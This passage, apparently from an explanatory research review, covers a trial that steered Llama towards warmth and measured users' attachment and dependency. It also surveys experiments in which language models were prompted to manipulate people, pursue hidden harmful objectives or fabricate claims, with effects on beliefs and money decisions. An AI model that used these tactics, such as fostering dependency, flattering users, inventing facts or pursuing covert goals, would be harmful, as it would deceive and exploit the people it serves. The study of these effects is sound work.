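σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls if adding the vector (*d* = +1) favours the warm reply, or if subtracting it (*d* = −1) favours the cold one. For example, if adding *v* doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the gains differ by about 1.39 and the loss is about 0.63, compared with 0.69 for a vector that has no effect. The procedure adjusts only *v*, not the model's weights.

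The team trained vectors for two sizes of Llama 3.1, at up to nine layers each. They chose the layer 31 vector for the larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, because it best balanced control over relationship-seeking with coherent text.

Since training rewarded the vector only for changing replies, it need not match whatever normally makes an unsteered Llama friendly.

### Checking the vector on people

Before the main trials, 297 people in a calibration study rated three prepared conversations and one live one, with the strength λ set between −1.5 and 1.5. They used six scales for relationship-seeking, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and three for coherence. They also ranked replies written at different strengths.

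Perceived relationship-seeking rose roughly linearly with λ between −1 and 1, and coherence showed no significant linear trend. The researchers saw signs of damage at ±1.5, so they used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0 (no steering), 0.5 and 1 in the main trials.

Checking coherence is important because steering strength can affect how well people understand a text, and researchers could otherwise mistake a reaction to muddled text for a reaction to its emotional tone. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated text that researchers had steered towards various emotions. Partial η², roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation that steering strength accounts for, was 0.49 for comprehensibility, 0.22 for joy and 0.11 for fear.

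In the calibration study, the model's sycophancy score rose steadily with λ, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, while its scores on a general knowledge test stayed between 80% and 82% over the range used in the trials. People who talked to a warmer model were therefore probably also talking to a more sycophantic one, and the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

### Why the researchers steered instead of prompting

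A prompt is a simpler way to vary a model's behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used prompts to create a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic model, then randomly assigned 800 people to one or the other. Two conditions can show whether the groups differ, but finding a peak at an intermediate level of sycophancy requires at least three.

Researchers can set λ to any number, which lets them draw a dose-response curve like those used for drugs. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of up to this form:

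outcome = *b₀* + *b₁*λ + *b₂*λ² + *b₃*λ³

Suppose *b₀* is 0, *b₁* is 4, *b₂* is −3 and *b₃* is −2. The outcomes at the five values of λ are then −5, −2.5, 0, 1 and −1. Comparing only the two extremes would show that the warmest model scored 4 points higher than the coldest, but would miss the higher score at λ = 0.5.

Researchers could also write prompts for five levels of warmth, but "fairly warm" and "very warm" may produce nearly the same replies. Kirk and colleagues compared steered Llama with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which received graded instructions. An automated judge rated the replies for relationship-seeking, and each one-unit increase in intensity raised the score by 2.39 points out of 10 for Llama, 1.83 for Claude and 0.78 for GPT-4o. This comparison slightly overstates the case for steering, because the models differed as well as the methods.

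The stronger argument for steering is that users can override a prompt. In simulated conversations, a user asked the model partway through to "act more like a tool" or to talk like a close friend. Requests for less warmth lowered the prompted models' scores by 3.9 to 4.5 points, while the steered model's score shifted by less than 0.25 on average. Over a month of conversations, participants with a prompted model could easily have changed their assigned treatment.

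However, this test covered the steered model only at ±1.5, so users might find it easier to override the weaker steering in the trials. Unsteered Llama shifted by 4.2 points, so the main analysis compares positive values of λ with negative ones. That comparison measures the difference between warm and cold models, which may be larger than the difference between a warm model and an ordinary one.

The comparison with drugs is also limited because people assigned the same λ may not receive the same dose of warmth. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering effects vary between inputs and are unreliable for many behaviours. The same λ might make the model much warmer in a conversation about divorce than in one about pensions. Random assignment still allows a fair estimate of the average effect of choosing a given λ.

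### The two trials

Both trials recruited UK adults from the same online pool, selected to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

| | Repeated exposure | Single exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at the start | 2,028 | 1,506 |
| Contact with the model | 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | One session of 30–40 minutes |
| Final measurements | At the end of the four weeks | About a month later, with no further sessions |
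| Participants at the end | 1,820 | 1,303 |

Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a value of λ. They also randomised whether the conversations were about personal wellbeing or UK politics, and whether the model had access to summaries of earlier chats.

Comparing values of λ within a trial can show cause and effect, but comparing one session with four weeks may partly reflect differences between the people who signed up, because the researchers did not randomise which trial a person joined. The two trials also differed in the length and content of their sessions.

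### People liked the model less but missed it more

After each conversation, participants rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. They answered questions about attachment every week, and most questions about their plans, beliefs and health at the end of the trial. The table shows how much the results for relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) exceeded those for relationship-avoiding models (λ below 0) in the four-week trial. It gives 95% confidence intervals where the paper's text has them and *p*-values elsewhere.

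| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval or *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 points | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Likeable | +5.44 points | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| Helpful | +0.22 points | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.04 points | *p* < 0.001 |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 points | *p* < 0.001 |
| Relying on the model | +2.71 points | *p* = 0.042 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.83 points | 3.20 to 8.46 |
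| Seeing the model as a friend, not a tool | +14.48 points | 11.67 to 17.28 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.01 points | *p* < 0.001 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.93 points | *p* < 0.001 |
| Emotional health | −0.02 standard deviations | −0.10 to 0.06 |
| Social health | +0.05 standard deviations | −0.04 to 0.13 |

Relationship-seeking behaviour made the models more appealing but no more useful, and the added appeal shrank over the sessions. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was about 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking models had fallen by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models had risen by 0.19.

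Companies that train chatbots by rewarding replies people prefer in a single conversation measure the appeal of warmth when it is strongest. For example, a bank that tested two chatbots for an afternoon might choose the warmer one and overestimate how much its customers would like it a month later.

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment mainly by agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Average agreement rose instead, by 1.92 points per week across all conditions and more steeply for warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. Meanwhile, the feeling of being understood fell by 1.70 points per week.

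People also had a stronger wish for future AI companionship after four weeks with a relationship-seeking model. In the single-exposure trial, λ had no detectable effect on this wish a month later. These results are consistent with an effect that needs repeated contact, but a trial that randomly assigned people to one session or twenty would give stronger evidence. The researchers asked people what they intended to do and did not track whether they later used AI for company.

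One measure was behavioural. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either leave at once or stay to say goodbye to the model. Staying took extra time and earned no extra pay. In the four-week trial, 44% stayed, compared with 28% in the single-exposure trial.

The goodbyes were weaker evidence for an effect of warmth than the questionnaires. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models, but the overall difference between positive and negative values of λ was not significant (*p* = 0.389), because many people said goodbye to the coldest model. The researchers suggest that these people were curious about how it would respond. This is plausible, since 15.8% of them felt worse about the model afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other strengths. If so, goodbyes reflected curiosity as well as attachment.

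### The strongest effects came at moderate strength

Engagement, attachment, seeing the model as a friend and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderately positive values of λ, and 0.5 had the greatest effect of the five values tested. The warmest model, at λ = 1, was less appealing and produced less attachment. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel when a robot looks almost human. The calibration study makes incoherent text an unlikely explanation, but the trial did not test why people responded less favourably to the warmest model.

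The trial tested only five values, so the peak could lie somewhat above or below 0.5, and it might be elsewhere for other users. A straight line, rather than a curve, best fitted the belief that AI really is conscious, so a company that made its chatbot warmer than 0.5 might reduce attachment while making that belief more common.

To place ordinary chatbots on this scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median model from 2025 scored about the same as Llama steered with λ = 0.28 (0.22 to 0.39), which is fairly close to the strength with the largest effects. This comparison uses only scores for the text, so it does not show that those models contain a similar direction or that people would respond to them in the same way.

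### One extra person with the dependency pattern for every 23

The averages could hide people who responded very differently, so Kirk and colleagues also examined how each participant's ratings changed. They distinguished between liking, based on how likeable and engaging the person found the model, and wanting, based on the sadness question. This gave four groups:

- 44.8% came to like the model more and want it more.
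- 19.1% declined on both.
- 12.7% liked it more without wanting it more.
- 23.4% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency.

They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would fall into the last group. That is an increase of about 4.3 percentage points, for example from 21% to just over 25%. In an earlier version of the paper, the figure was one in 20, or one in 12 when people also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

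Being in this group is not a clinical diagnosis. The study measured wanting with a single question, which participants answered four times, the last just as the study was ending. Someone who slowly grew bored with the model but was a little sad to finish could be counted as showing signs of dependency. Because λ was assigned at random, the difference between warm and cold models is more informative than the 23.4% itself.

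Participants who already used AI heavily reported more reliance, more sadness and more interest in future companionship. The researchers ran 104 tests of whether participants' characteristics changed the effect of a companion-like setting, meaning a warm model used for personal conversations. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. The trial therefore found that some groups responded more strongly to AI in general, but it did not show that warmth affected them more than it affected other participants.

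Memory of earlier chats had surprisingly little effect on most outcomes, although participants usually noticed when the model had this memory. They also thought the warmer models were more personalised, even when those models had no access to earlier chats.

### No detectable gain in health

The researchers used standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. After a month of conversation, neither score differed detectably between users of warm and cold models, so the trial found no benefit that might have eased concern about growing attachment. The intervals in the table are narrow enough to make a large average benefit or harm unlikely, but they provide little evidence about rare cases or effects that take longer than a month.

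Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.89 points more than relationship-avoiding ones (95% interval 1.67 to 4.12). This benefit also shrank over the month.

People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval for the difference −0.17 to −0.02). When the researchers compared both groups with people in the single-exposure trial, the political group had better emotional health and the personal group was about the same. They suggest that personal conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than causing direct harm, but this depends on comparing people who were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

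### How close relationship-seeking is to manipulation

Warmth does not by itself weaken anyone's reasoning. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk that presents the trial, lists relationship-seeking as a capability separate from deception and persuasion. A person might enjoy a friendly chatbot, return to it every day and still make careful decisions about money.

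Some of the behaviour that the vector promotes does fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation. A chatbot that claims to have had human experiences may instil a false belief, for example if it tells the saver that it once lost money by waiting too long. Such claims could partly explain the rise in beliefs about AI consciousness. But λ changed the jokes, simulated emotion, sycophancy and claims of experience together, so researchers would need to vary them separately to find out which of them affected people.

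The four-week trial also included tasks closer to the saver's case. Each week, participants talked to the model about moral dilemmas, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity and whether to continue with the study. In the political conversations, the researchers told the model to argue for one side. They plan to publish the results on influence in a separate paper, which could show whether a warmer model changes what people believe or do with their money. A larger donation alone would not mean that the model had manipulated anyone.

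Other recent studies of steering with human participants address different questions. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* reports ratings of how people perceived emotional text, not whether the text changed their beliefs or actions. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) reports interviews with eight people who had used activation steering themselves and were not the targets of its influence.

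## Why more manipulative text need not mean more influence

If a bank steered its chatbot away from false deadlines, the chatbot might still influence savers as much as before. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives one reason to suspect this, because people became most attached to a moderately warm model rather than the warmest one. Experiments on manipulation and persuasion also show no simple link between how manipulative a text is and how much it changes people. These experiments varied the model's prompt rather than its activations, but either change can affect readers only through the text.

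### Telling a model to manipulate people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They used prompts to steer the model in both AI conditions. In the condition the paper calls "explicit steering", they told the model to use manipulative cues. In "non-explicit steering", they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read static cards.

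In the policy conversations, a language model judge found at least one of eight manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% from the model given only the goal. The table shows the results for people's beliefs and actions, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts. A belief was "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least half the remaining distance to full agreement, for example from 60 to 80 out of 100. It "flipped" if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

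| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Static cards | Significant difference between the two prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% | No |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% | No |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% | No |
| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% | No |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% | Yes |
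| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% | No |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% | No |
| Finance: invested part of a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% | No |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% | Yes |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% | Yes |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% | No |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus for a trial supply | 11% | 10% | 10% | No |

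In public policy, the rate of cues more than tripled without a significant difference in any outcome. The model told to manipulate still had the higher figure in all twelve rows before rounding, though sometimes by almost nothing. For strengthened policy beliefs, the difference was 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to +6. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from the extra cues in that comparison, but not a small one.

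The health results are the best evidence that the prompt to manipulate made a difference, but the reason is unclear. Participants also rated the model told to manipulate as more knowledgeable (3.32 out of 5, compared with 2.78), more helpful and less repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model stick closely to its supplied information on health, and so made its conversations dull. The prompt to manipulate may have worked partly by making the model livelier. The researchers did not count cues in the health or finance conversations, so nobody knows how much the cue rate rose there.

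Beliefs and actions did not always change together either. Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to commit to an action or spend money in the health and policy experiments, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A bank that measured only savers' stated beliefs could misjudge what they would do with their money.

### Which cues went with changed beliefs

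Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether conversations containing a particular cue were more likely to change people's beliefs or actions. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in both. Attacking an out-group and making people doubt the information or institutions around them were associated with more change in beliefs.

The researchers did not randomise the cues, so the results don't show that guilt fails or that scapegoating works. The model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting, so guilt would be associated with failure even if it helped a little. Scapegoating may be associated with success because some policies are both easier to argue for and easier to blame on a group. The researchers also tested many associations without correcting for their number, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

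The judge's errors add further uncertainty. It was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones labelled by ordinary people. On a small sample of the difficult cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random errors of this kind usually make an association look weaker than it is.

Simulated users would not have solved the problem. When language models played the participants, the cue rates rose to 64.5% for the model told to manipulate and 22.3% for the model given only the goal, both more than double the rates with real people. The model's behaviour evidently depends on how the other party responds, so a cue rate measured with simulated users may not even accurately describe the text the model would write to real people.

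### A hidden aim worked about as well as a list of tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in a smaller trial. Researchers randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI agents and gave them hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The first agent tried to help the user, the second had a hidden objective to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of objective and a set of established psychological strategies, such as charm, guilt and urgency.

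In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option 12.8% of the time with the helpful agent, 42.3% with the agent that had only a hidden objective and 41.5% with the agent that also had strategies. In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative agent. The paper gives two figures for the helpful agent, 28.3% and 35.8%, but both are far lower.

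The strategies therefore added no detectable harm, but each agent had only about 40 people in each type of decision, too few to detect a modest difference. The agent without the list may also have come up with similar tactics by itself. The agent with the list most often tried to make people feel good, doing so in 45.8% of its replies in emotional scenarios and 29.8% in financial ones. It used urgency in only 3.0% of its financial replies and guilt in 2.4%. Making people feel good is not one of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted.

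Extra tactics might not help if people notice them. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked to the equipped agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the agent with only an objective. The groups were small, so this is a difference of about six people.

Reading a text is not a reliable way to judge how much it influenced someone. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports that harmful hidden incentives changed people's beliefs more than prosocial ones did. Language models that read the conversations predicted the change only moderately well, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, and systematically underestimated its size. If a bank asked a model to estimate how much each reply had influenced a saver, many of the estimates would be wrong.

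### More facts, true or false

If manipulative cues explain little of the effect, the number of factual claims in the text is the best candidate for explaining more of it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, each told to persuade them. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies and measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

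A prompt to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to reframe the issue in moral terms, or to draw out the person's own experiences, moved people less than the basic prompt. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Giving the models information about the person added only 0.43 points, so a chatbot with a detailed representation of a saver might not influence that saver much more than a chatbot without one.

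When told to supply information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The inaccuracy does not seem to be what persuaded people. In a separate condition, the researchers told a Llama model to fabricate information. It made inaccurate claims slightly more often, but its effect on opinions did not rise significantly and may have fallen slightly.

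*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the number of claims directly. Leading AI models moved people's attitudes more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had trained against one of the models. The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent after a delay of about 92 seconds, to match the length and speed of the debaters' writing. The average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, the AI's effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

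Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Counting cues can miss manipulation, because none of the eight cues in Akbulut and colleagues' list covers an ordinary factual claim that is false. Suppose the saver's chatbot made twenty calm claims about the risky fund's past performance and six were invented. The cue count would be zero, but the reply would be manipulative by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition because it misrepresents information. It might also persuade the saver to move more money than a false deadline would. A probe or feature built to detect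 pressure would probably miss it too.

It is harder to say whether a flood of accurate facts can be manipulative. Long, fast messages may weaken people's reasoning by giving them less chance to think of objections. If that explained the AI's advantage over human persuaders, the AI's effect should have faded faster. But when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since very little of either effect remained.

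### One change inside the model, many changes in the text

Suppose researchers steer the saver's chatbot with a direction for manipulation and find that savers move more money. The effect must have come from the text, provided the steering did not also change something like the speed of the replies. It is tempting to credit the effect to the false deadlines. But steering changes many properties of the text at once, and any of them might have moved the money. In the simplest case, where the effects add up, the total is

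change in decisions = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃ + …

Each *a* is how much the steering changes one property of the text, such as the rate of manipulative cues, the number of facts or the warmth of the tone. Each *b* is how much one unit of that property changes decisions. Researchers can estimate every *a* by comparing steered and unsteered text. A randomised trial gives the total on the left, but that leaves one equation with several unknown values of *b*.

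The unknown effects can also cancel out. Suppose a prompt to manipulate adds cues but leads the model to make five fewer factual claims per conversation. If each claim adds 0.30 points of persuasion, as the 2025 association suggests, losing five reduces persuasion by 1.5 points. If the cues add 1.5 points, the trial will show no difference. The lack of an effect in the policy experiment could therefore mean that the cues did nothing or that they made up for something the prompt removed.

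Researchers often try to separate the routes by statistical adjustment. In the 2026 experiments, the difference between AI and human persuaders was close to zero after adjustment for the number of claims. This would show that the number of claims caused the advantage only if nothing else affected both that number and the change in attitude. A curious person might ask more questions, receive more claims in reply and also be easier to persuade. Random assignment to a persuader does not remove this problem, because the number of claims was not randomly assigned.

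Limiting the AI's length and speed did not fully isolate the effect of its claims either. People who talked to the limited AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less, by about 12 points each. But they also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 to 7 points, and they found the AI more human. The separate findings agree, so the evidence that information matters is strong, but it does not show exactly how much effect one claim has.

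### What dividing one result by the other assumes

A calculation with made-up outcomes shows how much depends on the other properties of the text. Suppose 30% of people change their beliefs when a model has only a goal, and 32% do when it is told to manipulate. The cue rates are the ones from the policy experiment, so the increase in cues is 30.3 − 8.8 = 21.5 percentage points. Dividing one increase by the other gives

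2 / 21.5 ≈ 0.093

On this estimate, putting cues in every reply instead of none would change the beliefs of about 9 more people in 100.

The division is valid only if the prompt affects beliefs through the cues and in no other way. Economists and statisticians call this an exclusion restriction. It also takes a straight-line effect to extend the result from a 21.5-point increase to a 100-point one. The assumption about the route matters more, as three versions of the same trial show:

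| What else the prompt changed | Effect of that change | Effect left for the cues | Estimated effect of cues in every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 2 points | 9 points |
| A more confident tone | +1.5 points | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| Fewer factual claims | −1.5 points | 3.5 points | 16 points |

The trial's data are identical in all three rows, so researchers could tell which estimate is right only if they knew how the text's other properties affect people.

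The ratings in Akbulut and colleagues' study suggest that the assumption fails in practice. In the health experiments, the prompt changed how knowledgeable, helpful and repetitive people found the model. In the policy experiments, people found the model slightly less balanced when it was told to manipulate (3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.70). The cues may have caused some of these differences, but the prompts also differed in whether they forbade deception, which could have changed the model's factual claims.

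Steering with an internal direction has the same problem, because a more precise intervention inside the model does not guarantee a more precise change in the text. For example, steering with a direction that represented only the intention to hurry someone could still change which facts the chatbot chooses.

### How many people a test needs

Small effects require large trials. To detect a difference between two percentages, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

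*n* ≈ 16 *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two percentages and *d* is the difference between them, both written as fractions. For 30% against 32%, *p* is 0.31 and *d* is 0.02, which gives about 8,600 people per group. A slightly more exact formula gives 8,400.

Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs in groups of about 440 to 680 people. With about 680 people per group and outcomes near 50%, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points, so they would usually have missed a difference of 2 points. Studying flipped beliefs requires even more participants, because only people who start out on the other side can flip. These people made up about 44% of participants in the two AI policy groups, so filling two groups of 8,600 with them would mean recruiting about 39,000 people.

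The experiment that an interpretability researcher might most want to run would need even more people. Suppose steering removed every cue from the model that had only a goal, cutting the rate from 8.8% to zero and changing nothing else. If changed beliefs fall by 0.093 percentage points for each point of cues removed, they would fall by about 0.8 points in total, and detecting that would take about 50,000 people per group. The required number is so large because it is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, *d*, so halving the effect makes it about four times as large.

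Researchers can reduce these numbers by recording beliefs on a continuous scale and adjusting for each person's starting point, instead of counting who crosses a threshold. They can also study people or situations where they expect a larger effect. But a trial of a few hundred people that finds no difference between steered and unsteered chatbots is weak evidence against small effects, which could still matter for a chatbot with millions of users.

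### What people approve of and what changes them

Companies have far more data on which replies people prefer than on which replies change people. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for what the preferred replies have in common. For each pair of replies in a preference dataset, researchers can record the value of every feature in both and fit a model such as

log-odds that A is preferred = *w*₁[*f*₁(A) − *f*₁(B)] + *w*₂[*f*₂(A) − *f*₂(B)] + …

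A positive weight *w* means that replies in which that feature is more active tend to win. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) takes a related approach to training, in which preference training adjusts the model through readable SAE features.

Suppose a feature for urgency had a large positive weight. Training on the data would probably make the chatbot more urgent, so the finding could help explain where its false deadlines came from. The finding would not show that urgency makes savers act, because the raters may have liked urgent replies for sounding decisive and may have had no money at stake. A preference dataset also does not record what raters believed before and after reading.

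Sabour and colleagues' results show that agents with similar approval can differ greatly in influence. In the emotional scenarios, 86.4% of people found the agent with a hidden objective helpful, almost the same as the 87.1% who said so of the genuinely helpful agent. Yet the agent with the hidden objective led to harmful switches more than three times as often, a difference that an analysis of approval alone would have missed.

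People's accounts of how a text influenced them are not much better. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and an AI model raised an average of about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. The researchers had told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants rated it higher than the fundraisers on all seven mechanisms in the questionnaire, including emotional appeal and the prospect of regret. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

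### The legal test

The effect on people also matters under European law. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal methods and the exploitation of people's weaknesses only if serious harm results or is likely. Evidence from inside the chatbot could help establish the technique, for example by showing that an internal signal representing the user as an anxious saver leads the chatbot to give a false deadline. It could not show that the deadline changed the saver's decision, or that the decision caused serious harm.

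The word "likely" means that a regulator does not have to wait for savers to lose money. But forecasting harm still requires information that a model's activations do not contain, including an estimate of how people respond and, for the size of the harm, facts such as how much of their savings they move.

Trials cannot fill the whole gap, because researchers cannot ethically cause participants significant harm. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiments, people in the UK and the US could stake £1 or $1, which the researchers never invested. A regulator would have to judge whether someone who risks £1 after talking to a chatbot would also risk a pension. The researchers also recommend testing models for manipulative cues before release, partly because developers can measure a model's behaviour at that stage. Internal evidence is more useful for that purpose, because the aim there is to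 learn what the model does and why, rather than how it affects the reader.
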